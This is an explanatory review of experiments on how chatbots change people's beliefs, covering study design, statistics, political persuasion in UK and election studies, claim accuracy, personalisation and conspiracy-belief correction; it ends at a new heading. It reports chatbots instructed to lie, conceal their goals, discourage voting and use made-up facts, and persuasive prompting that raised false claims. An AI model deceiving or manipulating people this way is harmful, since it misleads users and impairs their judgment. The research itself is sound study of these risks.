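# How chatbots change human beliefs and choices: the experimental evidence on persuasion and manipulation

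## How a chatbot persuasion experiment works

In a chatbot persuasion experiment, people state a belief, talk with a chatbot that tries to change it, and then state the belief again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train the models further (post-training) to answer questions and follow instructions. Whoever deploys a model can also give it a system prompt, a set of written instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. A researcher can switch the same model from tutoring maths to arguing for a tax cut with a single paragraph of instructions.

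The instructions researchers give the chatbot can be blunt. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers told the model that it was a "confederate" in an experiment, that the participant had signed a waiver accepting deception, and that it was "authorised to lie". In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) told theirs to persuade with facts and evidence and to keep that goal hidden. Prompts like these let researchers learn what a model can do on request, but not how often it would try the same thing unasked. Promising the model a debriefing and no bad consequences also probably lowers any reluctance it learned in post-training.

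### Persuasion, manipulation and related terms

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) divide influence into coercion, exploitation and persuasion. Coercion works through incentives that a person cannot realistically refuse, such as a threat of violence. Exploitation takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances. Persuasion influences a person's beliefs or actions in a way they could, at least in theory, resist.

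Persuasion is either rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, which the listener can inspect and reject. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair the person's decision-making. Deception, which means instilling a false belief, is one form of manipulation. A chatbot may also manipulate someone without saying anything false, for example by exploiting a lonely person's guilt.

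Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep this scheme but treat nudging as separate from it. Nudging means changing how options are laid out, for instance by making one of them the default. In the earlier paper, El-Sayed and colleagues instead list defaults and the selective presentation of facts among the mechanisms of AI persuasion, and give that group an intermediate risk of harm. The disagreement matters somewhat in practice, because a chatbot instructed to argue one side will usually leave out some facts.

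El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise but also shames the client's body. Hidden goals make the distinction harder still. For Akbulut and colleagues, rational persuasion relies on transparent goals, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot would not qualify, because it argued from evidence but was instructed to conceal its purpose. El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition doesn't require transparent goals, so the same chatbot would meet it as long as its facts were sound, although their paper also ranks lack of transparency among the most harmful mechanisms. Readers therefore have reason to check the system prompt when a study describes its chatbot as "persuasive" rather than "manipulative".

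Both papers distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Manipulation harms the process by definition, because it undermines the person's ability to deliberate, even if they end up better off. Even rational persuasion can have a harmful outcome. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine an AI system that rationally persuades someone to eat more healthily and thereby triggers an eating disorder.

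Akbulut and colleagues turn the distinction into two measurements. Propensity, their proxy for process harm, is the share of a model's replies that contain at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. Efficacy, their proxy for outcome harm, is how often people's beliefs or actions change in the intended direction. Higher propensity did not reliably go with higher efficacy. Efficacy is a loose proxy because it measures changes in belief or action, which may not harm the person. Ethics rules forbid researchers to cause real injury. Efficacy also doesn't distinguish people who yielded to a manipulative cue from people who found an argument convincing.

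### The standard design

These studies are survey experiments. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, from EGAP, explains that researchers randomly assign respondents to conditions, so differences between the groups reflect the effects of the conditions plus some random noise. The clearest template for the chatbot version is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reports three studies with 76,977 adults in the UK.

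Participants came from Prolific, a company that supplies researchers with people who take online studies for pay. Newcomers first had to pass a short writing test. They then read a consent form, which mentioned that they might talk with an AI model. After giving some demographic details, they received one political issue at random. For the first rating, they scored three items about the issue from 0 to 100 and explained their answer in a text box.

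Software then randomly assigned each person to a condition. Those in the main treatment groups chatted with a model that was instructed in its system prompt to argue for a fixed position. Each conversation had to last between two and ten turns, where a turn was one message from the participant and one reply. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, participants answered the same three items again, explained any change in their answers and rated the conversation.

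The session ends with a debriefing, which matters most when the researchers have misled participants. Akbulut and colleagues, who had invented the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their study, showed participants a video and a text and then made them take a comprehension quiz. Some teams also contact participants again later. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) did so after one month. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited five to ten months before asking about the same issues again. Durability is the share of the immediate effect that remains at follow-up. If an effect of 10 points has shrunk to 4, durability is 40%.

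Most of these teams preregister their studies: before collecting data, they deposit a dated plan stating their hypotheses, outcomes and analyses. A researcher who tests twenty comparisons at the usual 5% threshold should expect about one "significant" result even if there are no real effects, and a plan on file makes it hard to pass that result off as what the study was designed to test. A preregistered paper can still contain unplanned analyses. In the 2025 project, the researchers preregistered the overall test of whether larger models persuade better, but not the separate tests for two kinds of model. The 2026 team did not preregister its long follow-up. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also decided in advance how small a difference they would treat as negligible, 3.7 points on the 100-point scale, so that they could distinguish a negligible effect from inconclusive data.

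### What each comparison group isolates

Any persuasive effect is a difference from something, and the something varies a good deal between studies.

The simplest comparison is with people who have no chat. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants in the control condition went straight to their final decision, while those in two other conditions talked to a chatbot first. Comparing the control group with the chatbot users measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the extra time spent on the problem. The two chatbot conditions differed only in the system prompt, which made one chatbot more sycophantic (readier to agree and flatter), so comparing them measures the effect of the prompt alone.

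An active control is a group that also chats with an AI, but about something neutral. *DeliberationBench* (2026) used travel. Six of its twelve issues concerned how chatbots and people interact, so using a chatbot might itself have changed someone's views on them. Comparing against a neutral chat removes that influence, along with the effects of the interface's novelty and of answering the same question twice. It does not remove the effect of thinking about the issue. A person who spends ten minutes typing out their views on immigration may change them slightly whatever the chatbot replies, and the comparison counts that change as an effect of the chatbot.

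A static message is a fixed text that the person reads but cannot answer. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had the same models write 200-word static messages to see what conversation adds. But a nine-minute conversation also contains far more material than a 200-word message, so the difference in persuasion reflects both interactivity and the amount of material.

Comparing a chatbot with a human persuader shows whether the chatbot changes people's views more than a person would in the same role. The 2026 team put both behind the same text interface, did not tell the people being persuaded which one they were talking to, and disabled copying and pasting to stop the human persuaders from pasting in AI text. People and models still differ in typing speed and message length, among other things. The team also kept an active control. Without it, the team could have ranked the persuaders but not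 measured how much either one changed people's views.

Some studies have no group that receives no persuasive material. All 1,500 of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants talked to the same persuasive chatbot, because the study compared the effects of what people were told about it beforehand. Their headline figure of 12.6 points for people who received no disclosure is therefore a before-and-after change, and is not directly comparable with effects measured against a neutral chat. Akbulut and colleagues used slanted information cards as their baseline, so a null result means the chatbot did no better than the cards, which may themselves have persuaded people.

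### Reading the numbers

Take some invented figures. A treated group talks with a persuasive chatbot, and its average agreement with a policy goes from 40 to 52. A control group chats about travel and goes from 40 to 42. The persuasive effect is the difference between the final averages:

52 − 42 = 10 points

The treated group moved by 12 points but would have moved by 2 without the treatment, so the estimated effect is 10 points. Random assignment justifies this subtraction because it makes the treated and control groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences.

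In practice researchers fit a regression, which in its plainest form is

final rating = *a* + *b* × first rating + *c* × treated + noise

where "treated" is 1 for people who met the persuasive chatbot and 0 for everyone else, and *c* is the effect. Including the first rating makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that each invented group has 500 people and that final ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) of 30. The simple difference of 10 points then carries a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points either way. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first rating cuts the margin to about 2.2.

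To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation. Here that gives 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33 standard deviations, often written as *d* = 0.33. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) needed some such conversion because its seven studies measured outcomes on 5-point, 7-point and 101-point scales and as yes-or-no answers. The converted result depends on how much the sample disagreed to begin with, so the same 10 points would be 0.5 standard deviations in a group with a standard deviation of 20. An average also doesn't show how much each person changed. An average of 10 points could mean that everybody moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

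Actions such as signing a petition need another unit. Say that 30% of the treated group signs and 20% of the control group does, again with invented figures. The odds of signing are the signers divided by the non-signers:

- treated: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43
- control: 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

The odds ratio is 0.43 ÷ 0.25, or about 1.71, where 1.0 would mean no difference. 50% more people signed, a gap of 10 percentage points, though 1.71 is easily misread as "71% more people signed". The same odds ratio could also describe a rise from 1% to 1.7%, so readers need the underlying percentages to judge the size of the effect.

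Akbulut and colleagues also report odds ratios for beliefs, after sorting participants into those whose beliefs changed and those whose beliefs did not. One of their categories is a "flip", in which a participant crosses the midpoint of 50 towards the side the chatbot argued for, so a move from 49 to 51 counts as a flip but a larger move from 5 to 45 does not.

### Threats to validity

Participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear. A World Bank blog post calls the general habit social desirability bias, and calls it an experimenter demand effect when the behaviour changes with the treatment. Only a demand effect distorts a comparison between groups, because a habit that both groups share cancels out. Chatbot studies look vulnerable to demand effects, because someone who rates a policy, hears ten minutes of argument for it and then gets the same question again can guess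 the hypothesis. An active control offers little protection, because participants who chat about travel get no such hint.

Evidence from other kinds of experiment suggests that demand effects are fairly small. *Demand effects in survey experiments* tested five designs with more than 12,000 participants. Telling some of them what the study was meant to show did not alter the treatment effects, though this may be because people who skimmed did not take in the hint. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) shifted participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 classic tasks, and estimated bounds that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. With the standard deviation of 30 points used above, that is about 4 points, which could account for a meaningful part of a 10-point effect but not all of it. A recent overview, *How Serious Are Experimenter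 Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), also concludes that the impact is probably limited and that good design normally deals with it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also argue that the persuasion was real because some of the chatbots' effect on political attitudes remained many months later, when people had little reason to keep pleasing a researcher. This argument is sound, but it applies only to the 1.9 points that remained of the original 12.9. The other 11 points may have been real persuasion that faded, but they may also have included some politeness.

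Drop-out is a fairly small problem in these experiments. If people who dislike the chatbot's arguments quit before the second rating, the average among those who remain will overstate its effect. In the 2025 studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and the losses differed somewhat between conditions. The main findings held when the researchers assumed that those who left had not changed their minds at all. In the invented example, if 5% of the treated group left and would have stayed at 40, the true average would be 51.4 instead of 52. The 2026 team lost 3.5% to 5% of participants, unevenly in two of its four studies, and computed Lee bounds. This method estimates the effect after trimming the highest ratings from the group that kept more of its members, and again after trimming the lowest ratings instead. The chatbots' lead over human persuaders remained in both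 estimates.

The effect of paying people for their attention is harder to correct for, because payment is part of the design. The 2026 study paid persuadees about £12 an hour. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, participants could earn extra if their conversations scored well for being "engaged and on-topic". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required two rounds of chat, and they point out that people in a real campaign could ignore the message or leave sooner. Such experiments estimate the effect on people who have the conversation. If only one person in twenty would have it unpaid, an effect of 10 points among those who talk becomes an average of half a point across everyone the campaign approached.

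Measurement errors can be harder to notice. The answer to a single question depends partly on its wording and partly on chance, so the stronger studies average the answers to three. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report a reliability of 0.90 for their three questions (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 would mean the answers agree perfectly). If the questions are about equally good, one alone would have a reliability of roughly 0.75. Random error mostly makes an effect harder to detect. A misleading question is worse because it can make an effect appear where there is none. The meta-analysis warns in particular about asking people how effective they found a message, which may overstate how much it would persuade them.

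Panel members have chosen to take part in studies, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people who would not opt in to such conversations may respond differently. Some respondents may be AI agents, which can now fill in online surveys cheaply. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tried a range of checks in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, and no single check reliably caught all the agents.

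Estimates of how often AI completes online surveys in place of people vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, puts automated respondents at 1% or less on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, where they made up 11–16%. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two studies used different tests and may have drawn on different pools of people. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study with the lower estimates recruited participants with high approval ratings, and Prolific, a survey platform with an interest in the result,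 paid for it. The political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders cannot examine the detection tool.

Human participants may also let a chatbot write their side of the conversation. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* calls this partial mediation, and puts reported use of language models at close to a third in crowd-work tasks that, like a persuasion chat, involve a lot of writing. The effect on the results is unclear, since an AI respondent might yield to every argument or hold rigidly to an assigned persona. Researchers quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* worry more about ordinary carelessness, whose effect is easier to predict. If one panel member in ten clicks through both ratings without reading, a true effect of 10 points among attentive participants will be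 measured as 9 points.

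## Experiments in which a chatbot argues for a political position

In a 2025 project, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models argue for 707 positions on British political issues, in areas such as immigration, housing and tax. The reported total of 76,977 participants counts many people more than once, because the same Prolific members could join more than one of the three studies. According to the supplement, 42,357 separate individuals took part. Each study ended with a debriefing, so returning participants already knew the chatbot's purpose.

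A persuasive conversation had an average effect of 9.4 points on the 0–100 scale, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position.

The models were more persuasive in conversation than in a static message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, the message had an effect of 6.9 points and conversation added 3.6. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains as 41% and 52%, although 2.9 is 48% of 6.1. Among people who answered a follow-up a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained. That estimate does not cover other models.

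By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. They used language models to test two explanations of how people change their minds on controversial issues in the United States. The first is customisation, the idea that a message should work better when it fits the reader. The second is elaboration, the idea that people change their attitudes when they think actively about an argument, which an interactive exchange should encourage. Customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than the generic one either.

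Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind were smaller. That could explain much of the disagreement, because a small study can easily miss a real gain of three points. The British gain may also be due as much to longer conversations as to elaboration.

### Model size, training and prompts

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the amount of computation used in its initial training. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in computation went with an extra 1.6 points of persuasion. That comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of post-training, because the companies that build the largest models also post-train them in ways they do not disclose. The team therefore gave a set of open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, the same basic training in conversation. Among these, each tenfold increase went with an extra 1.8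 points. Among the models that companies had post-trained, the estimate was only 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so size did not reliably predict persuasiveness in that group.

Two versions of GPT-4o show how much post-training can matter. By outside estimates they are the same size, but the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. On the team's fitted line, a gain of 3.5 points from size alone would take roughly 160 times as much computation. This figure is rough because the sizes of the commercial models are estimates and the calculation extends the line well beyond the models tested. The comparison also doesn't show which part of OpenAI's post-training made the difference, or whether OpenAI intended it.

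The team also trained models to persuade, using two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. In reward modelling, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. At each turn of a live chat, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

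Imitation added 0.3 points to the open models' effect, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Choosing among drafts added 2.3 points to their baseline of 7.3. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues report that choosing among drafts raised the effect of the smallest model tested, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points to the commercial models' baseline of 9.8. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too alike to leave much choice.

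They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. But the small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to pick its replies, and it took tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants to train GPT-4o for this. Anyone copying the method would need both, or a cheaper substitute.

Prompts are much easier to change. The software randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, had an effect of 8.3 points. A prompt that told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more. Two techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the basic prompt: deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length, and moral reframing, which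 ties a position to the listener's own moral values. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that both may work better for human persuaders, for instance if people find an AI less empathetic.

### Claim density and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the success of the information prompt to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. With this prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in effect between all the conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The researchers also expect claim density to give AI an advantage over even the best human persuaders, who cannot produce information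 as quickly.

The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims, and a prompt that asks for evidence may also change other things, such as how confident or relevant the replies sound. The correlation between claim density and persuasion across prompts was 0.77, but the 95% interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. The team used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). The team counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% of all claims did. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under the other prompts but 62% under the information prompt. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

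The information prompt gave people roughly twice as many accurate claims and four or five times as many inaccurate ones. Under that prompt, a conversation with 25 claims at 62% accuracy contains about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 in a conversation with 10 claims at 78% accuracy.

Post-training showed a similar pattern. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Reward modelling made the open models more persuasive and lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Training them to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points but made them no more persuasive.

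The falsehoods may have helped to persuade people, or they may have been a by-product of producing so many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. When they told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information prompt. This was a weak test, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A comparison across all the conditions provides better evidence. After the researchers adjusted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive.

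Finally, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what someone could achieve by using every effective technique together. They used a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, training, prompt and personalisation would work best, then measured the actual effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The effect averaged 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. These conversations contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conversations, so each contained nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part may be getting unpaid people to sit through so much argument, citing early work by Chen, Kalla and colleagues.

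### Conversations about real elections

Views about a candidate in a live election might be harder to shift than views about a policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested this before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 for one leading candidate to 100 for the other, and named the policy issue that mattered most to them. In the American experiment, half named a personal quality instead. They then had three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes, with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of the two candidates. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

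The researchers also ran an experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise and regulate psychedelic drugs. The table gives the main results, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Vote | Participants | Gap between opposing chatbots, in points | Gap when chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | not tested |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
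| Polish president | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts measure, people without extreme views | 193 | 22.7 (17.0 to 28.5) | not tested |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked to one side's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, so it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. On average, each chatbot moved people by about 5 points in Canada and about 1.4 in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues' average of 9.4 points came from a comparison with people who had no persuasive conversation, so it is comparable to these per-chatbot averages rather than to the full gaps.

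The American effect is small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is not much larger than that of traditional political advertisements. They suggest that voters had already heard so much about Donald Trump, and to a lesser extent Kamala Harris, that a few more facts made little difference. The Massachusetts result fits this explanation, since few people had probably thought much about psychedelics. Even among the 99 strong opponents of the measure, a chatbot raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control group, though the small sample makes the interval wide (6 to 24 points). These opponents also became more favourable to legalising drugs in general, but not to legalising cannabis.

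In the United States, the chatbot for Harris also raised the share of people who said they would vote for her by 2.1 percentage points, and the chatbot for Trump raised his share by 1.4. In Canada and Poland, about 10% of the people who had not supported a candidate switched to that candidate after talking with the chatbot that supported the candidate. These figures compare answers before and after the conversation, and they probably overstate the effect somewhat. Someone who starts as a non-supporter can only remain one or become a supporter, so even random changes of answer look like persuasion.

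The researchers also told the chatbots in the American experiment to encourage their candidate's supporters to vote and to discourage the opponent's supporters from voting. Encouragement raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points, even though most already put it at or near 100%. Discouragement had no detectable effect. The researchers did not check who voted, because they debriefed participants before the election to avoid influencing it.

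In Canada and Poland, the conversations affected how people felt about the other side. Poles who talked to a candidate's chatbot felt 4.5 to 5.1 points warmer towards that candidate's voters than Poles who talked to the rival chatbot. In Canada, the corresponding gaps were 2.2 points for the Liberals and 3.9 for the Conservatives. The Conservative gap was larger among people who had started out colder towards the party, so the chatbots did more than please existing supporters. The comparison cannot show how much of each gap came from one chatbot warming people to a party and how much from the other putting them off it. In the United States, feelings towards Democrats and Republicans did not change.

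After 41 days, 34% of the effect on Americans' candidate preference remained. Lin and colleagues calculated this figure by taking each person's change during the conversation and estimating how much of it remained at follow-up, so it measures something different from Hackenburg and colleagues' similar durability figure of 36% to 42%. They chose this method because a gap of 2.9 points would shrink to about 1 point, which is hard to detect. In their simulations, directly comparing the two groups detected the lasting effect in 41% of the scenarios, while their method detected it in 85%.

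The method is more sensitive, but it counts every lasting change, whatever caused it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that it is correlational, but argue that little besides the chatbot could have affected people in the eight minutes between their first two answers. Their argument is mostly convincing, although a person who changed their mind simply by thinking about the election for eight minutes would still count as lastingly persuaded.

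### Did the facts do the persuading?

In the first version of their paper, which covered only the United States and Massachusetts experiments, Lin and colleagues tried to explain why the chatbots were persuasive by scoring the conversations for 27 strategies. Politeness, evidence and replies tailored to the person's concerns were associated with larger changes of opinion. One anonymous referee objected that this analysis was merely correlational, according to the peer review file that *Nature* later published for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. A chatbot might, for instance, be more polite and offer more evidence when the person is already friendly and open to persuasion, in which case these strategies would predict larger changes of opinion without causing them.

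Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected that the researchers had instructed the chatbots to be respectful and fact-based, so it was unsurprising that they were. Nai and Vargiu later wrote *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the published research.

Lin and colleagues responded with the Canadian and Polish experiments, in which they removed one element at a time. When they told the chatbot not to use facts or evidence, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell by about 60% in Canada and nearly 80% in Poland. In another Polish condition, they dropped the detailed advice on how to persuade and told the model only which candidate to support. The gap did not shrink significantly, and the chatbot still used mostly the same strategies. The models therefore argued from evidence without much prompting, which largely answers Nai and Vargiu.

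Random assignment also answers the objection about correlation for the instruction as a whole, but it doesn't show what exactly the instruction removed. A third referee pointed out that the prompt also banned rationality and critical thinking, and called it "extremely lobotomizing". According to Lin and colleagues, the models mostly told stories instead. The experiments therefore show that a chatbot loses most of its influence when it can use neither facts nor reasoned argument, but not how much of that loss comes from the missing facts alone. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding facts instead of removing them, and together the two projects make a strong case that people respond to apparent evidence.

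Lin and colleagues found larger effects among people who initially opposed the chatbot's candidate. Part of that difference arises because existing supporters have little room to move further on the scale. But the fact that opponents moved goes against a well-known theory in political psychology, politically motivated reasoning, which holds that people resist facts that threaten their political side. If the theory were right, stories or appeals to identity would be a better way to reach opponents, and a strong version of it predicts that facts would hardly move them at all.

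The chatbots' evidence did not have to be accurate to persuade people. The chatbots arguing for Trump made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for Harris, and Lin and colleagues found the same imbalance in the opening replies of 12 models. The chatbots arguing for the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland were also less accurate. Vargiu and Nai, quoted in Nature Asia, stress that this happened even though the researchers had told the models to be truthful.

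Some of these accuracy ratings are debatable. In one conversation, the chatbot cited economic growth under Trump as proof of his competence. The AI fact-checker rated this inaccurate because the growth had largely continued a trend from the Obama years, but that objection is closer to disputing an argument than to correcting a fact.

The pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris one but did no better, which suggests that inaccurate claims are not especially persuasive. This agrees with Hackenburg and colleagues' view that falsehoods are a by-product, but neither project randomly varied accuracy enough to test this conclusively. Either way, the instruction that persuades best also produces more false claims, and a campaign that only wants votes has little reason to remove them if they do it no harm.

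### The dispute over personalisation

Many people worry most about AI persuasion because a chatbot could exploit personal information about them. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) defines microtargeting as tailoring messages to an individual or group so that the messages are more persuasive. The paper adds that microtargeting depends on people responding differently to the same message, which some researchers dispute.

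Suppose that one argument moves half the population by 12 points and the other half by 8, while a second argument does the reverse. Either argument alone has an average effect of 10 points, and matching each person to the better one raises the average to 12. If both arguments moved everyone by 10 points, matching would gain nothing, however much the persuader knew. (These figures are invented.)

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information. The simplest put the person's first rating and their written explanation of it in the chatbot's prompt. The other two used such information, plus nine further details such as age, gender, party and trust in AI, in fine-tuning or in the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points (95% interval 0.2 to 0.6) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point. The researchers take this as evidence that people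 mostly respond to political arguments in similar ways. It could also mean that these models were not very good at using the information.

The chatbots without personal information could still respond to whatever the person told them during the conversation. The experiment therefore measured how much it helps a chatbot to have information about someone before the chat begins, beyond what they reveal during it. In the simplest version, much of that information was an explanation that the person might well have given in their first message anyway.

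Lin and colleagues distinguish personalisation that responds to a person's particular beliefs and concerns from personalisation that matches the message to their values and identity, which is what most earlier research studied. In the American experiment, chatbots that did more of the first kind were more persuasive. When the researchers tested this experimentally in Poland, by telling the chatbot to use arguments that would appeal to all voters, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell by only 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This supports the referee's complaint about correlations. The Polish estimate is imprecise, however. Its interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 3, so personalisation could still have accounted for more than half of the 10-point gap.

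By contrast, Matz and colleagues reported gains from personalised messages in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024). Hackenburg and colleagues cite them among the researchers who stress the power and dangers of personalisation. The conflicting findings are compatible if the gain depends on the unpersonalised version used for comparison. A fixed message for a general audience can't adapt to its reader, so knowing something about the reader could improve it a good deal, but a chatbot already learns about the person as they talk. Even so, Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from customising messages in the United States, so personalisation does not reliably improve fixed messages either.

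For political conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues' result deserves the most weight because it has by far the largest sample and the narrowest interval. It covers short chats with strangers, about whom the chatbot had at most a page or so of facts. None of these experiments tested an assistant that has kept months of someone's private conversations, which would know far more about that person.

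## Experiments that correct or spread false beliefs

Positions on housing or tax are rarely true or false, so the political experiments provide little evidence on whether a chatbot leaves people better or worse informed. Most conspiracy theories are false, so experiments on them can test this more directly. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) began this line of research by testing whether OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could talk people out of conspiracy theories they already believed.

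American participants first rated 15 common conspiracy theories, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). They also described a theory in their own words and explained what had convinced them. The software put the theory and the person's rating of it into the model's system prompt, and sent the explanation as the first message of the chat. The prompt instructed the model to persuade the person "based on their own reasoning", so it could respond to the reasons each person gave. One person thought Princess Diana had been killed in a plot to let Prince Charles remarry, and the model pointed out that he did not remarry until eight years after her death. An active control group chatted about an unrelated topic.

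Three rounds of conversation reduced people's belief in the conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, relative to their first ratings. A rating of 80, for example, would fall to 64. Belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation had not covered also fell, by about 2.5 points. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

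In June 2026 *Science* attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* says that participants had not been screened quite as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The researchers released corrected data in September 2026. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people, down from 2,190, and the average drop is still about 20%. The original paper said the effect lasted "undiminished" for at least two months, as Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported. The corrected summary says only that the effect remained at two months, so it may have faded somewhat. Only the first of the two studies included that follow-up.

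The main finding looks secure. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found a similar effect on beliefs rooted in centuries of prejudice, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A tailored conversation reduced their confidence in a claim more than a plain statement that it was wrong, but fitting the arguments to their values made no significant difference.

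To find out why the conversations work, *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions on 1,297 people. The effect persisted in most versions and also appeared when people thought they were talking to a human expert. The researchers conclude that facts and evidence are essential to it.

### Theories about breaking news

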